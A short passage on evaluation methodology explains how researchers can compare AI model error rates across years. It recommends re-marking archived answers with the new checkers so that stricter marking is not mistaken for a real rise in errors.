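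Researchers can compare years more safely by putting a new set of questions to the old and new models in the same week. Companies often withdraw old models, so researchers should also keep the old answers, with the sources available at the time, and have the new checkers mark a sample of them. If the old checkers found errors in 20 percent of that sample and the new checkers find errors in 30 percent, part of any rise in the published rate comes from stricter marking.
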